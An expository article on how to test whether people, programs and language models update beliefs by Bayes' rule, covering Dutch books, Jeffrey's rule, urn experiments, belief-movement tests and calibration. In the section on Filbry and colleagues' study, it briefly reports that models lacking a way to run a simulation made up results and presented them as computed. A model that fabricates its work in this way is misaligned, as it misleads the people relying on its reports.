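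A person sees only one result, so the examiner has to ask what they *would* report after the other, and they may not know. The examiner can instead show different results to different people, but this works only if everyone starts with the same beliefs and responds to evidence in the same way. A program is easier to test because the examiner can restart it from the same point and show it each result in turn.

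### What the respondent thought might happen

This test assumes that the respondent has the same list of possible results in mind as the examiner. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if the examiner places no limits on how subjects picture the experiment, "anything goes", meaning that any behaviour fits standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. If the experiment fixes the possible signals, standard updating can be tested, because it requires the prior to lie between the posteriors (or, for several claims, strictly inside the region the posteriors mark out).

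Molavi (2021) illustrates the excuse with an example in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*. A large group of people all assign a claim probability 0.5. After each receives a private signal, a quarter are at 0.8 and the rest are certain the claim is true. Every signal raised the probability, so these people appear to have failed the test.

But suppose they had also expected, with probability 0.4375, a third kind of signal that would have proved the claim false. They gave probability 0.3125 to the signal that takes them to 0.8 and 0.25 to the one that makes them certain. The average is then 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5, which is where they started. Nobody received the third kind, so they were badly wrong about which signals to expect, but each of them followed Bayes' rule.

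| What the examiner assumes about the group | What the posteriors must do | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| They know how often each signal occurs | Average out to the prior | Refuted (the average is 0.95) |
| They expect the signals that occur and no others | Have the prior between them | Refuted |
| They allow for the signals that occur, and perhaps others | Give no probability to anything the prior ruled out | Not refuted |

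Molavi proves that the last condition is the only one that still applies when there are finitely many possibilities and the examiner assumes nothing more about what people expected. If their prior rules nothing out, no pattern of later beliefs can show that they aren't Bayesian.

Shmaya and Yariv suggest that an experiment can plausibly limit what subjects imagine by producing the information in front of them. Someone who watches the examiner draw a marble from a bag of black and white marbles has little reason to expect a third colour. The direct test avoids the problem differently, by having the respondent state the probabilities of E and of "H and E" in advance. The respondent then can't defend a failed update by citing unusual expectations about E, and can only claim to have learned something other than E.

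### A Dutch book spread over time

The philosopher David Lewis extended the Dutch book argument to changes of belief, and Paul Teller first reported this extension in 1973. The Stanford article gives the general method. Suppose the respondent who reported 0.38 and 0.24 will certainly say 0.5 instead of 0.63 after a positive result. The examiner sells them three tickets before the result arrives. If the result is positive, the examiner buys a fourth ticket from them at their new price.

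| Ticket | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1, sold to the respondent | $38 if the result is positive and the patient is sick | 0.24 × $38 = $9.12 |
| 2, sold to the respondent | $24 if the result is negative | 0.62 × $24 = $14.88 |
| 3, sold to the respondent | $5 if the result is positive | 0.38 × $5 = $1.90 |
| 4, bought from the respondent after a positive result | $38 if the patient is sick | 0.50 × $38 = $19.00 |

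The respondent pays $25.90 for the first three tickets. If the result is negative, they collect $24. If it is positive, they collect $5 on the third ticket and $19 from selling the fourth, which is also $24. It then makes no difference whether the patient is sick, because the respondent has to pay out on the fourth ticket whatever they win on the first. So they lose $1.90 in every case, although each price was fair by their own probabilities when they agreed to it.

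The first two tickets together make a bet that the examiner calls off if the test is negative. The respondent pays $24 for a chance at $38 and gets the $24 back if the test is negative. That is a fair price for someone whose probability of sickness given a positive result is 24/38, or 0.63. After a positive result, the respondent sells the same chance for $19, losing $5. The third ticket spreads this loss across both results, so the respondent loses money either way. If the respondent's probability would instead rise above 0.63 after a positive result, the examiner reverses all the bets.

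*Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a smaller version for someone who overreacts to evidence. They sell a bet for $0.50 and buy it back for $0.60 after seeing the evidence, and a side bet on the evidence returns $0.08 of the $0.10 they lost. They lose $0.02 overall whatever happens.

### Why the bookmaker has to know the rule

The examiner must choose the first three tickets before the result arrives, and the right choice depends on what probability the respondent will report afterwards. If the respondent unexpectedly says 0.75 after the positive result, the fourth ticket costs the examiner $28.50, and the respondent makes a profit of $7.60. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a betting strategy can guarantee a profit only if the respondent has committed in advance to departing from conditionalisation in a particular way.

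An ordinary Dutch book uses only the respondent's own probabilities. If the examiner wins by secretly knowing what the respondent will do, the loss doesn't show a fault in the respondent's beliefs, because anyone can lose money to a person who knows more than they do. This matters when the respondent is a program. An examiner could run a copy first, see what it reports after a positive result, and then bet against the original, even though the program might have had no way to predict its own answer.

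The remaining argument concerns plans. A respondent who reports 0.38 and 0.24 but says "if the test is positive, I'll go to 0.5" puts two prices on the same bet. They would pay $24 for it now, on condition that the test is positive, and they plan to sell it for $19 after a positive result. The Stanford article calls this a kind of inconsistency, though less like a contradiction than incoherent reports at a single time are. The examiner can look for it before showing any evidence by asking what the respondent would report after each result.

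The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took the objection further in a view he called *radical probabilism*, which holds that a rational change of belief doesn't have to come from conditionalising on anything. Someone might give 0.5 to a mathematical claim, think about it for an hour and arrive at 0.9. They have observed nothing new, and they couldn't have planned the change, because planning it would have meant doing the thinking already. Radical probabilists still accept limits on belief change. For example, if you expect your probability to rise, you should raise it now.

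If an examiner finds a mismatch in the direct test and rules out other explanations for it, they have shown that the respondent is not a Bayesian. Showing that the respondent is irrational requires a further argument, and the Dutch book argument works only if the respondent had planned the mismatch.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Jeffrey also proposed a rule for evidence that leaves you unsure what you saw. Suppose the respondent glimpses the test result in poor light and ends up 70% confident that it is positive. Jeffrey's rule takes the answers that conditionalisation would give for each result and averages them, using the new probabilities of the results as weights:

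new P(H) = 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10 ≈ 0.47

If the respondent were certain of a positive result, the weights would be 1 and 0, and the rule would give the usual 0.63. The examiner can test the rule by asking for three probabilities before the glimpse (for E, for H, and for both together) and two after it (for E and for H). Whatever probability the respondent gives to a positive result after the glimpse, their new probability for the disease should lie between 0.10 and 0.63.

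The rule assumes that the glimpse changes the respondent's mind about the disease only by changing their mind about the result. If they also saw the patient crying, they may reasonably go above 0.63. Jeffrey didn't treat the assumption as a strict requirement. The Dutch book argument for his rule, like the one for conditionalisation, works only against people who plan to break the rule.

The order of two pieces of uncertain evidence can matter as well. Suppose a respondent gives 0.4 to "Strigli wins and it rains", 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each happening alone. A blurred weather map raises their probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.6, and Jeffrey's rule then raises their probability of a win to 0.56. A crackling radio report raises the win to 0.6, which brings rain to 0.62. If the radio report had come first and moved the win to 0.6, and the map had then moved rain to 0.6, the respondent would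 have ended with 0.62 for a win and 0.6 for rain. Two people could therefore end up with different probabilities while both following the rule. Ordinary conditionalisation on certain evidence gives the same result in either order.

### People and urns

Psychologists and economists often test updating with urns of coloured marbles, because the subjects can see how the evidence arises. Suppose one urn has 70% red marbles and another has 30%, and a coin toss decides which one the examiner will use. The examiner draws twelve marbles, putting each one back, and gets eight red. This result is about 30 times as likely with the mostly red urn as with the other ((0.7 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 30), so a subject's probability that the examiner is using the mostly red urn should rise from 0.5 to 0.97. Someone who stops at 0.75 has given the evidence about a third of its proper weight.

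Psychologists call this error *conservatism*. The opposite error, *base rate neglect*, is giving too little weight to the prior. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* traces conservatism to experiments by Phillips and Edwards in 1966 and base rate neglect to work by Kahneman and Tversky in 1973, and notes that people often make both errors at once. But results vary. *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors* (Bland and Rosokha, 2021) cites recent studies in which people gave new information too little weight, and a 1995 study by El-Gamal and Grether in which Bayes' rule described most behaviour well.

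Bland and Rosokha ran an experiment with 84 students at the University of Texas at Austin. Each urn held four marbles, of which one, two or three were black. The students watched one kind of urn being picked at random from urns whose contents they knew. The other kind already held two marbles of unknown colour when the students arrived, and the experimenters then added one black and one white. The students chose repeatedly between a fixed sum and a gamble that paid $33 if the next marble was black (or, in other rounds, white) and $5 otherwise. They made these choices before any draws, after three draws, and after three more.

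Bland and Rosokha estimate that 60% of the students updated by Bayes' rule for both kinds of urn, and that another 25% did so only when they knew the odds. When the second group didn't know the odds, their behavior fit a model in which people hold several priors, discard those that make the draws too unlikely, and act on the most pessimistic of the rest.

The analysis sorted each student into whichever of the two models fitted better, so the 60% classed as Bayesian were closer to Bayes' rule than to one particular rival. They would not necessarily pass the direct test. The choices also measured updating only coarsely. The fixed sums were about $3 apart, and six black marbles in a row, the strongest possible evidence, would raise the value of the gamble on the known kind of urn by only about $6 for a Bayesian who cared only about average winnings. That evidence should therefore have moved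 such a student about two steps along the list.

The result also depends on what is assumed about the students' initial beliefs. When Bland and Rosokha assumed that the students considered only the three possible mixtures of marbles, the model with several priors fitted better than Bayes' rule for both kinds of urn. Bayes' rule fitted better when they allowed the students to start from beliefs that didn't match what they had been told, and this second analysis fitted the choices far better overall. An examiner who announces a prior and checks the posterior against it may therefore mistake a different prior for an error in updating. The direct test avoids this because it uses the respondent's own prior.

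Confidence in a prior can also affect how much people update. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) showed people a grid of black and white squares, and the proportion of each colour gave the prior. People who looked at the grid for longer were more confident about the prior, and gave it more weight and new signals less weight. In theory, this kind of confidence should not change the average posterior of a group of Bayesians.

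### Language models and their own likelihoods

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can measure its priors, likelihoods and posteriors without asking it for numbers. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) did this for models from five families in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, a conversation about literature ends with the speaker naming a favourite author, either Shakespeare or Austen. The evidence is an earlier remark that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured how many times more probable the remark was, according to the model, if the speaker favoured Austen than if the speaker favoured Shakespeare, and checked whether the remark changed the model's odds between the two authors by the same factor.

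Across 6,460 such cases, the models usually moved in the right direction but not far enough. For the largest model listed, a version of Qwen 2.5 with nearly 15 billion parameters, the correlation between expected and actual updates was 0.74, and its updates went in the expected direction 76% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, its actual updates grew 0.48 times as fast as the expected ones. At that rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about three, so a model that starts at a probability of 0.5 moves to 0.75 instead of 0.91. The smallest models had correlations of about 0.5.

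The correlation alone would be a poor test, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. The small size of the updates is better evidence, but the method may account for some of the shortfall. Random errors in the measured likelihoods would make the updates seem to respond less strongly to the likelihoods than they really do. Imran and colleagues don't know why every model moved too little. They suspect this is connected to their pieces of evidence being much less probable, as continuations, than the authors' names. All the models they tested were trained only to predict text.

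A model can also change its probability too much. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system that searches for scientific hypotheses, asked GPT-4o about the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The model gave the claim a probability of 0.96, then 0.51 after seeing experimental evidence. An explicit Bayesian calculation combining the prior with the evidence gave 0.74. For a simple yes/no claim, a fall from 0.96 to 0.51 is right only if the evidence is about 23 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The paper concludes that the model ignored its prior, though this is a single example.

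*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the most recent of these studies, suggests that how well a model updates depends greatly on whether it may reason before it answers. The researchers had models play Twenty Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden animal by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, the model gave a probability for each animal on a list. The researchers also asked it how likely each answer would be for each animal, and used these estimates to calculate what the probabilities should have been. For example, if a model thinks "yes" to "does it swim?" is three times as likely for an otter as for a cat, a "yes" should triple the otter's odds against the cat.

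Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from those implied by their own likelihoods after a few questions. Reasoning greatly reduced the gap for the three models that could use it, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The comparison is imperfect because the list of candidate animals changed after every question, which strict conditionalisation doesn't allow.

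In a second task, Filbry and colleagues invented eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart, and gave the models every probability they needed. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct class was, on average, more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the models came very close to the exact posteriors, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. This task has the same weakness as the disease question with all its numbers supplied.

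A harder version had no exact formula, so the models needed to run a simulation. When they had no way to run one, they made up results and reported them as if they had. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal Bayesian. An examiner who reads only the final probability may not notice that the model never did the calculation.

The results also depend on whether the examiner asks the questions in one conversation or several. Filbry and colleagues found that models contradicted themselves in more than half of most sets of related questions when each question had its own conversation. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Imran and colleagues used a separate run of the model for each prior, likelihood and posterior, so part of the mismatch they found may be incoherence between sessions. To test updating alone, the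 examiner should ask for the earlier reports, show the evidence and ask for the new report in one conversation, although the model can then adjust its new report to fit the earlier ones.

Researchers can also train a model to update well, but its behaviour may match a Bayesian's on the surface and still come from a different kind of computation, according to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026). In the paper's task, a model has to work out a user's preferences and recommend something. A Bayesian would form beliefs from the evidence, compare the expected value of each option, and then choose. Recommendations alone don't show whether a model holds the right beliefs, because it could choose well without them or choose badly despite having them. An examiner should therefore ask for the probabilities as well, preferably about kinds of evidence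 that the training didn't cover.

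## Judging changing forecasts when the evidence is unseen

Suppose a respondent gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next US presidential election, moves to 54% and then 78% after two surprising news stories, and drops to 44% after an economic forecast. An examiner who sees only these four numbers can't check each update against Bayes' rule, because the check requires the respondent's earlier probabilities for the evidence. The examiner may not know what the respondent read, either.

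The size of the changes still provides a test. A Bayesian who keeps learning should, on average, become more certain, so large changes that bring no extra certainty are suspicious. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this election example to introduce an exact version of the idea.

### Why movement should match the fall in uncertainty

As in the disease example, a Bayesian's present probability is the weighted average of the probabilities they might hold later. The report can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Someone who reports 0.8 today may think their report has an 80% chance of rising to 0.9 by next week and a 20% chance of falling to 0.4, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Mathematicians call a sequence a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything so far, is always its present value. Its expected value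 at any later step is then also its present value, so the examiner doesn't need to see every report.

Augenblick and Rabin measure the *movement* of a series by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure the uncertainty in a report *p* by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the respondent is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. If the report changes from *p* to *q*, then

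(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2*p* − 1 is fixed when the respondent reports *p*, and the expected value of *p* − *q* is 0 by the martingale property. The expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a whole series. If the respondent eventually learns the truth, their uncertainty ends at 0, so the expected total movement is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first report.

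Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. The claim that both will land heads starts with a probability of 0.25.

| Tosses | Reports | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 12/16 divided by 4, or 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. The two are equal only on average, since no single case has a movement of 3/16. A first toss of heads raises the uncertainty from 3/16 to 4/16.

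The average movement is also 3/16 if the respondent sees both coins at once. The report then jumps to 1 a quarter of the time, for a movement of 9/16, and otherwise drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. If the changes weren't squared, the average total movement would be 0.5 when the respondent sees the coins one at a time, but 0.375 when they see both together. An examiner who doesn't know how the evidence arrived needs a measure whose average is the same either way.

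### How much movement is too much

A series that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25. Movement can't be negative, so the chance that it exceeds 5 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, those cases alone would bring the average above 0.25. An examiner who sees a movement above 5 can therefore reject, at the 95% level, the hypothesis that the series came from a Bayesian with correct expectations about the evidence. For other starting points, the cutoff is the initial uncertainty divided by 0.05, which is 1.8 for a series that starts at 10%.

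For forecasts that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin lower the cutoff to 2.69 by also using a limit on how much the movement can vary, and to 2.07 with a longer proof. They believe, based on numerical work, that the true cutoff is about 1.31.

To see how extreme these numbers are, suppose the respondent goes from 50% to 80%, then keeps swinging between 80% and 20%. The first change adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the movement, and each later swing adds 0.6² = 0.36.

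| Cutoff | Full swings needed | Movement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 5.13 |
| 2.69 | 8 | 2.97 |
| 2.07 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 1.31 (not proved) | 4 | 1.53 |

If the series ends with a surprise, such as a claim at 20% turning out to be true, the last jump adds 0.64 and the respondent needs two fewer swings. Gradual changes add much less. Someone who goes from 20% to 80% in six equal steps adds only 0.06. The election forecaster's movement so far is 0.21, below the expected total of 0.23 for a series that starts at 35%, so those four reports are not suspicious.

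The cutoffs are high because they have to hold for every possible kind of evidence. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, each piece of evidence had a three-in-four chance of pointing the right way, and only 5% of Bayesian series had a movement above about 0.65.

An examiner who picks the levels 20% and 80% before the series begins can do better by counting swings directly. A Bayesian at 80% thinks there is at most a one-in-four chance of ever falling to 20%. If the chance were higher, the average of the later probabilities would be below 80%, even if the forecast rose to 100% in every other case. By symmetry, the chance of rising from 20% to 80% is also at most one in four. Three full swings therefore have a probability of at most 1/64, or about 1.6%, so three are enough to reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is Bayesian at the 95% level. This argument fails if the examiner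 chooses the levels after seeing the series, because almost any series looks unlikely once you pick out its most unusual feature.

All these limits depend on probabilities staying between 0 and 1. If the respondent reported an expected inflation rate instead, we couldn't call any amount of movement excessive without knowing something about how uncertain they were. Their estimate could move back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 many times if they thought values in the thousands were possible.

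### Why a quiet series proves nothing

A respondent who moves too little is harder to catch than one who moves too much, because a Bayesian's report can also move very little. Suppose a politician will win an election in 100 days unless they make a serious gaffe, and the daily risk of a gaffe gives them a 50% chance of avoiding one throughout. Each day without a gaffe raises a Bayesian's probability by less than one percentage point. Half the time there is no gaffe, and the report rises from 50% to 100% with a total movement of only about 0.003. The other half of the time, a gaffe sends the report to 0 in one jump, and the movement averages about 0.5. The overall average is still 0.25.

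With more days and smaller steps, the movement in the quiet case can be as close to 0 as you like, even if the respondent ends up certain. So an examiner can never reject a single series for moving too little. They can sometimes reject a quiet series because of where it starts and ends. A slow climb from 2% to 100%, like a sudden jump, should happen at most once in 50 times.

With enough series of forecasts, the examiner can detect too little movement as well as too much. Augenblick and Rabin show that 200 independent series starting at 50% should have a combined movement between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. For 20 series, the upper limit is 16.2 and there is no lower limit.

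Their main test is less cautious. For each of many changes of report, it subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement, then checks whether the average difference is further from 0 than chance would explain. They recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3, because the usual statistical approximation can fail badly on a large set of tiny changes. In their simulations, a Bayesian failed this test about 5% of the time. A respondent who gave every piece of evidence 1.2 times its proper weight failed it 62% of the time with 100 series, but only 10% with ten.

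The test cannot detect predictable changes from a forecast of 50%. The factor 2*p* − 1 is then 0, so the movement equals the fall in uncertainty whatever the next forecast is. Someone who always goes from 50% to 75% passes, although they could have predicted the rise. An examiner can catch this by checking whether the average change is 0.

### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

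Augenblick and Rabin applied their main test to three large sets of forecasts. The last column gives the total movement divided by the total fall in uncertainty, which should be close to 1 for Bayesians with correct expectations.

| Source | Forecasts | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | World events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball website | The winner, updated during each game, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
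| Betfair, a betting exchange | The winner, from odds during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 286,257 events | 1.046 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Random reporting errors can inflate movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this excess, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. The excess also seems to be a stable habit. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. More than one habit could produce this ratio, though. In the simulations, overweighting the evidence by about a fifth produced roughly the same ratio, and underweighting the prior by slightly more than 5% would too.

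The FanGraphs algorithm's forecasts moved about 7% too little. It apparently estimated each team's chances from how often teams in similar situations had won over the previous ten years or so. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that baseball may have changed since those games. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm will keep reporting 90% for teams that go on to win. An algorithm can therefore fail the test even if nobody would call it irrational.

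The betting odds came closest to a ratio of 1. When Augenblick and Rabin removed very small bets, the ratio fell from 1.046 to 1.012. However, market odds combine the actions of many people, so the result doesn't show that any one bettor was a Bayesian. An average can also hide errors that cancel, and these odds moved too much early in the matches and too little later.

An examiner can look for such cancellation by grouping the changes, as long as the grouping uses only what was known before each change. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) proposes grouping them by the strength of the evidence, since the equality holds for any part of a series. In its card experiments, people changed their probabilities too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence.

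### A Bayesian with the wrong idea of the evidence

Suppose a respondent starts at 50% and believes a pundit is right 90% of the time, independently each day. The respondent moves to 90% when the pundit says "yes" on Monday and returns to 50% when the pundit says "no" on Tuesday. If the pundit keeps alternating, each day adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the movement, for a total of 5.12 after 32 days. This exceeds even the highest cutoff, although the respondent followed Bayes' rule in every update and was wrong only about the pundit.

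Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, generalizes this objection. A Bayesian's reports form a martingale according to the Bayesian's own beliefs about what evidence will arrive, but the evidence actually arrives according to the facts. So if the reports fail the test, the respondent may not be a Bayesian, or may be a Bayesian who is mistaken about how the evidence arises.

In the earlier example, which comes from another version of Molavi's paper, everyone starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.8 or 1. They had also expected a third kind of signal, which never arrives. The table shows what each person believed in advance about the signals and whether the claim was true.

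| | Signal leading to 0.8 | Signal leading to 1 | Some other signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Claim false | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 1 |

Bayes' rule gives 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8 after the first signal and 0.25 / 0.25 = 1 after the second. In Molavi's example, the two signals that arrive are equally common whether the claim is true or false, so they provide no evidence about it. The person's starting probability of 0.5 can be correct, with the only mistake being about what the signals mean.

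The same method works for almost any change. To explain a rise from 0.2 to 0.8, the examiner supposes that the respondent had expected some signal with probability 0.25, and had given the claim a probability of 0.8 if that signal appeared. Since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, this accounts for all of the respondent's original probability for the claim, so any other signal would have shown the claim to be false. Each later change needs another imagined signal.

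The only exceptions, by Molavi's result mentioned earlier, are changes that give a positive probability to something that previously had probability 0. (With infinitely many possibilities, there is also a technical limit on how much the probabilities can grow.) For a single yes/no claim, a probability of 0 or 1 must therefore never change. The result holds for any number of reports, even if the examiner observes a huge group of people who start with identical beliefs. It also holds if the examiner sees some of the evidence, as long as the respondents might have received other evidence in private.

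However, a Bayesian whose forecast swings three times between 20% and 80% must have thought beforehand that there was at most a 1/64 chance of this, whatever they believed about the evidence. They can remain a Bayesian only by admitting that something they considered very unlikely has happened. If this happens on one topic after another, their beliefs about evidence are clearly poor, but that doesn't break Bayes' rule.

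The direct test and controlled experiments remove most of the excuse, but both require the examiner to know what evidence might arrive. An examiner who can't list the possible evidence can ask the respondent to predict their own next report. Someone who reports 50% now, and expects to report 80% next week with probability 0.9 and 40% otherwise, is predicting an average of 76%. A Bayesian who expected to keep updating by Bayes' rule would predict an average equal to their current 50%.

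### What the examiner may conclude

In this table, "well-informed" means that the respondent's beliefs about how evidence arises are correct.

| What the examiner sees | What follows |
|---|---|
| A report of 0 or 1 that later changes | The respondent isn't a Bayesian, unless they met evidence to which they had given probability 0 |
| One series from 50% with movement above 2.07 | A well-informed Bayesian would do this at most one time in 20 |
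| One series from 50% that hardly moves | Nothing |
| 200 independent series from 50% with total movement below 14.6 or above 85.4 | Well-informed Bayesians would do this at most one time in 20 |
| Many series whose average movement clearly differs from the average fall in uncertainty | It is very unlikely that all the respondents are well-informed Bayesians |
| Many series whose average movement matches the average fall in uncertainty | The respondents passed this test, but opposite errors may have cancelled |

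Only the first row can provide a conclusive refutation. The others provide statistical refutations of the claim that the forecaster is both a Bayesian and well-informed. The 20% excess among the volunteers is therefore strong evidence that something was wrong with their forecasting, but it doesn't show whether they misapplied Bayes' rule or applied it correctly to news they trusted too much.

### Language models that learn from their own answers

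A language model can be tested in a way that avoids Molavi's objection, because it can generate the evidence itself and so can't be wrong about how that evidence arose. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, showed models a list of results, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin, and had them continue it. Each model drew a new toss from its own probabilities and added it to the list before predicting the next one. A model learns nothing about the coin by generating tosses, so its average prediction for a later toss should have been the same as its prediction for toss 51.

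Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now old. When the models generated 25 more coin tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 more, failures became more common. On lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

Long lists make this test hard to pass. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on shorter lists. The test also works only if the model treats the tosses as coming from one unchanging coin. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin could give later tosses different probabilities from toss 51, and would fail the test without updating incorrectly.

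*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers told two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question repeatedly, and recorded the exact probability of each option after every answer. In a typical example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few answers it had given separately reduced the drift, and training it to make its early probabilities match its later ones reduced it further.

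The probabilities a model settles on aren't necessarily better. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used its repeated answers. With five separate answers added to the prompt, its accuracy returned to 78%. A steady average also isn't enough to satisfy the martingale property, because upward drift after some answers could cancel downward drift after others.

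### Language models that reason or receive new data

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether a model's first opinion predicts how its opinion will change as it reasons. They compared many questions and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

For a well-informed Bayesian, *M* should be 0. If *M* is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 more, on average, than a claim that starts at 0.1. He and his colleagues call a positive *M* "belief entrenchment", because high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones.

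They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the beliefs it expressed. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. The score averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting and 0.103 for debates about values. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, most scores were slightly negative, and none differed from 0 by more than chance could explain.

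He and colleagues cite Molavi for the martingale property, but Molavi's objection applies to their result too. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that claims it puts at 70% are true 90% of the time. Good reasoning will then raise most of the 70% forecasts and lower forecasts that started below 50%, so the score will be positive even though the model is improving. On forecasting questions, however, set-ups with scores further from 0 tended to have less accurate final forecasts, which is hard to explain if the models were only correcting their caution. He and colleagues didn't find this link for the decisions about papers.

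Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4. The models chose batches of experiments, such as which chemical reactions to run, and saw each batch's results before choosing the next. The researchers estimated how likely the models thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination. These probabilities moved too much in all five models, and the scores were negative, so the models were overreacting to the data. The largest changes came after the first batch of results.

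Random errors in measuring the beliefs could have produced both signs of overreaction, because a measurement that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one. Akke and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated Bayesian, which appeared to overreact until they corrected for the errors. The language models' overreaction remained after the same correction. Such errors would lower He and colleagues' scores, so they can't explain why those scores were positive.

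The two studies are compatible. The models in the study by He and colleagues mostly thought further about information they already had, while those in the study by Akke and colleagues received new results. A model that overestimated how much one batch of experiments can reveal would seem to overreact even if it followed Bayes' rule perfectly. An examiner could rule out this explanation by asking the model to predict the results of each batch, then giving it made-up results drawn at random from its own predictions. A Bayesian's probabilities would then have to stay the same on average, however little it knew about chemistry.

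## Checking reports against the truth

The tests so far compare a respondent's reports with one another. An examiner who knows the right answers, or can wait for them, can also compare the reports with the facts. The usual method is to group the answers by stated probability and calculate the share of each group that was right. If the respondent is calibrated, that share should be close to the stated probability.

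Many of these tests use questions with two possible answers, such as whether Denver or Phoenix has more people. The respondent picks one and gives a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. The examiner should fix the questions, the groups and the pass mark before seeing any answers. Otherwise the examiner could make almost anyone look overconfident by dropping a few questions that the respondent got right.

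### How many questions it takes

Suppose the respondent gives 90% to each of 20 unrelated claims. They should expect about 18 to be true, but luck will move the number up or down. If they are calibrated, the chance that exactly *k* of the claims are true is

20! / (*k*! × (20 − *k*)!) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1²⁰⁻ᵏ

The sum of these chances is how often a calibrated respondent would do badly. The last column gives the corresponding figures for an overconfident respondent who says 90% but is right only 80% of the time.

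| Claims that prove true | Chance if the real rate is 90% | Chance if the real rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 17 or fewer | 32% | 79% |
| 16 or fewer | 13% | 59% |
| 15 or fewer | 4.3% | 37% |
| 14 or fewer | 1.1% | 20% |

An examiner who wants to fail at most 5% of calibrated respondents should therefore fail anyone who gets 15 or fewer right. But the overconfident respondent would fail this test only 37% of the time, so passing it is weak evidence of calibration.

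To catch that respondent 80% of the time, the examiner needs about 69 questions. The standard formula, which the online calculator *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion* uses, gives

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69

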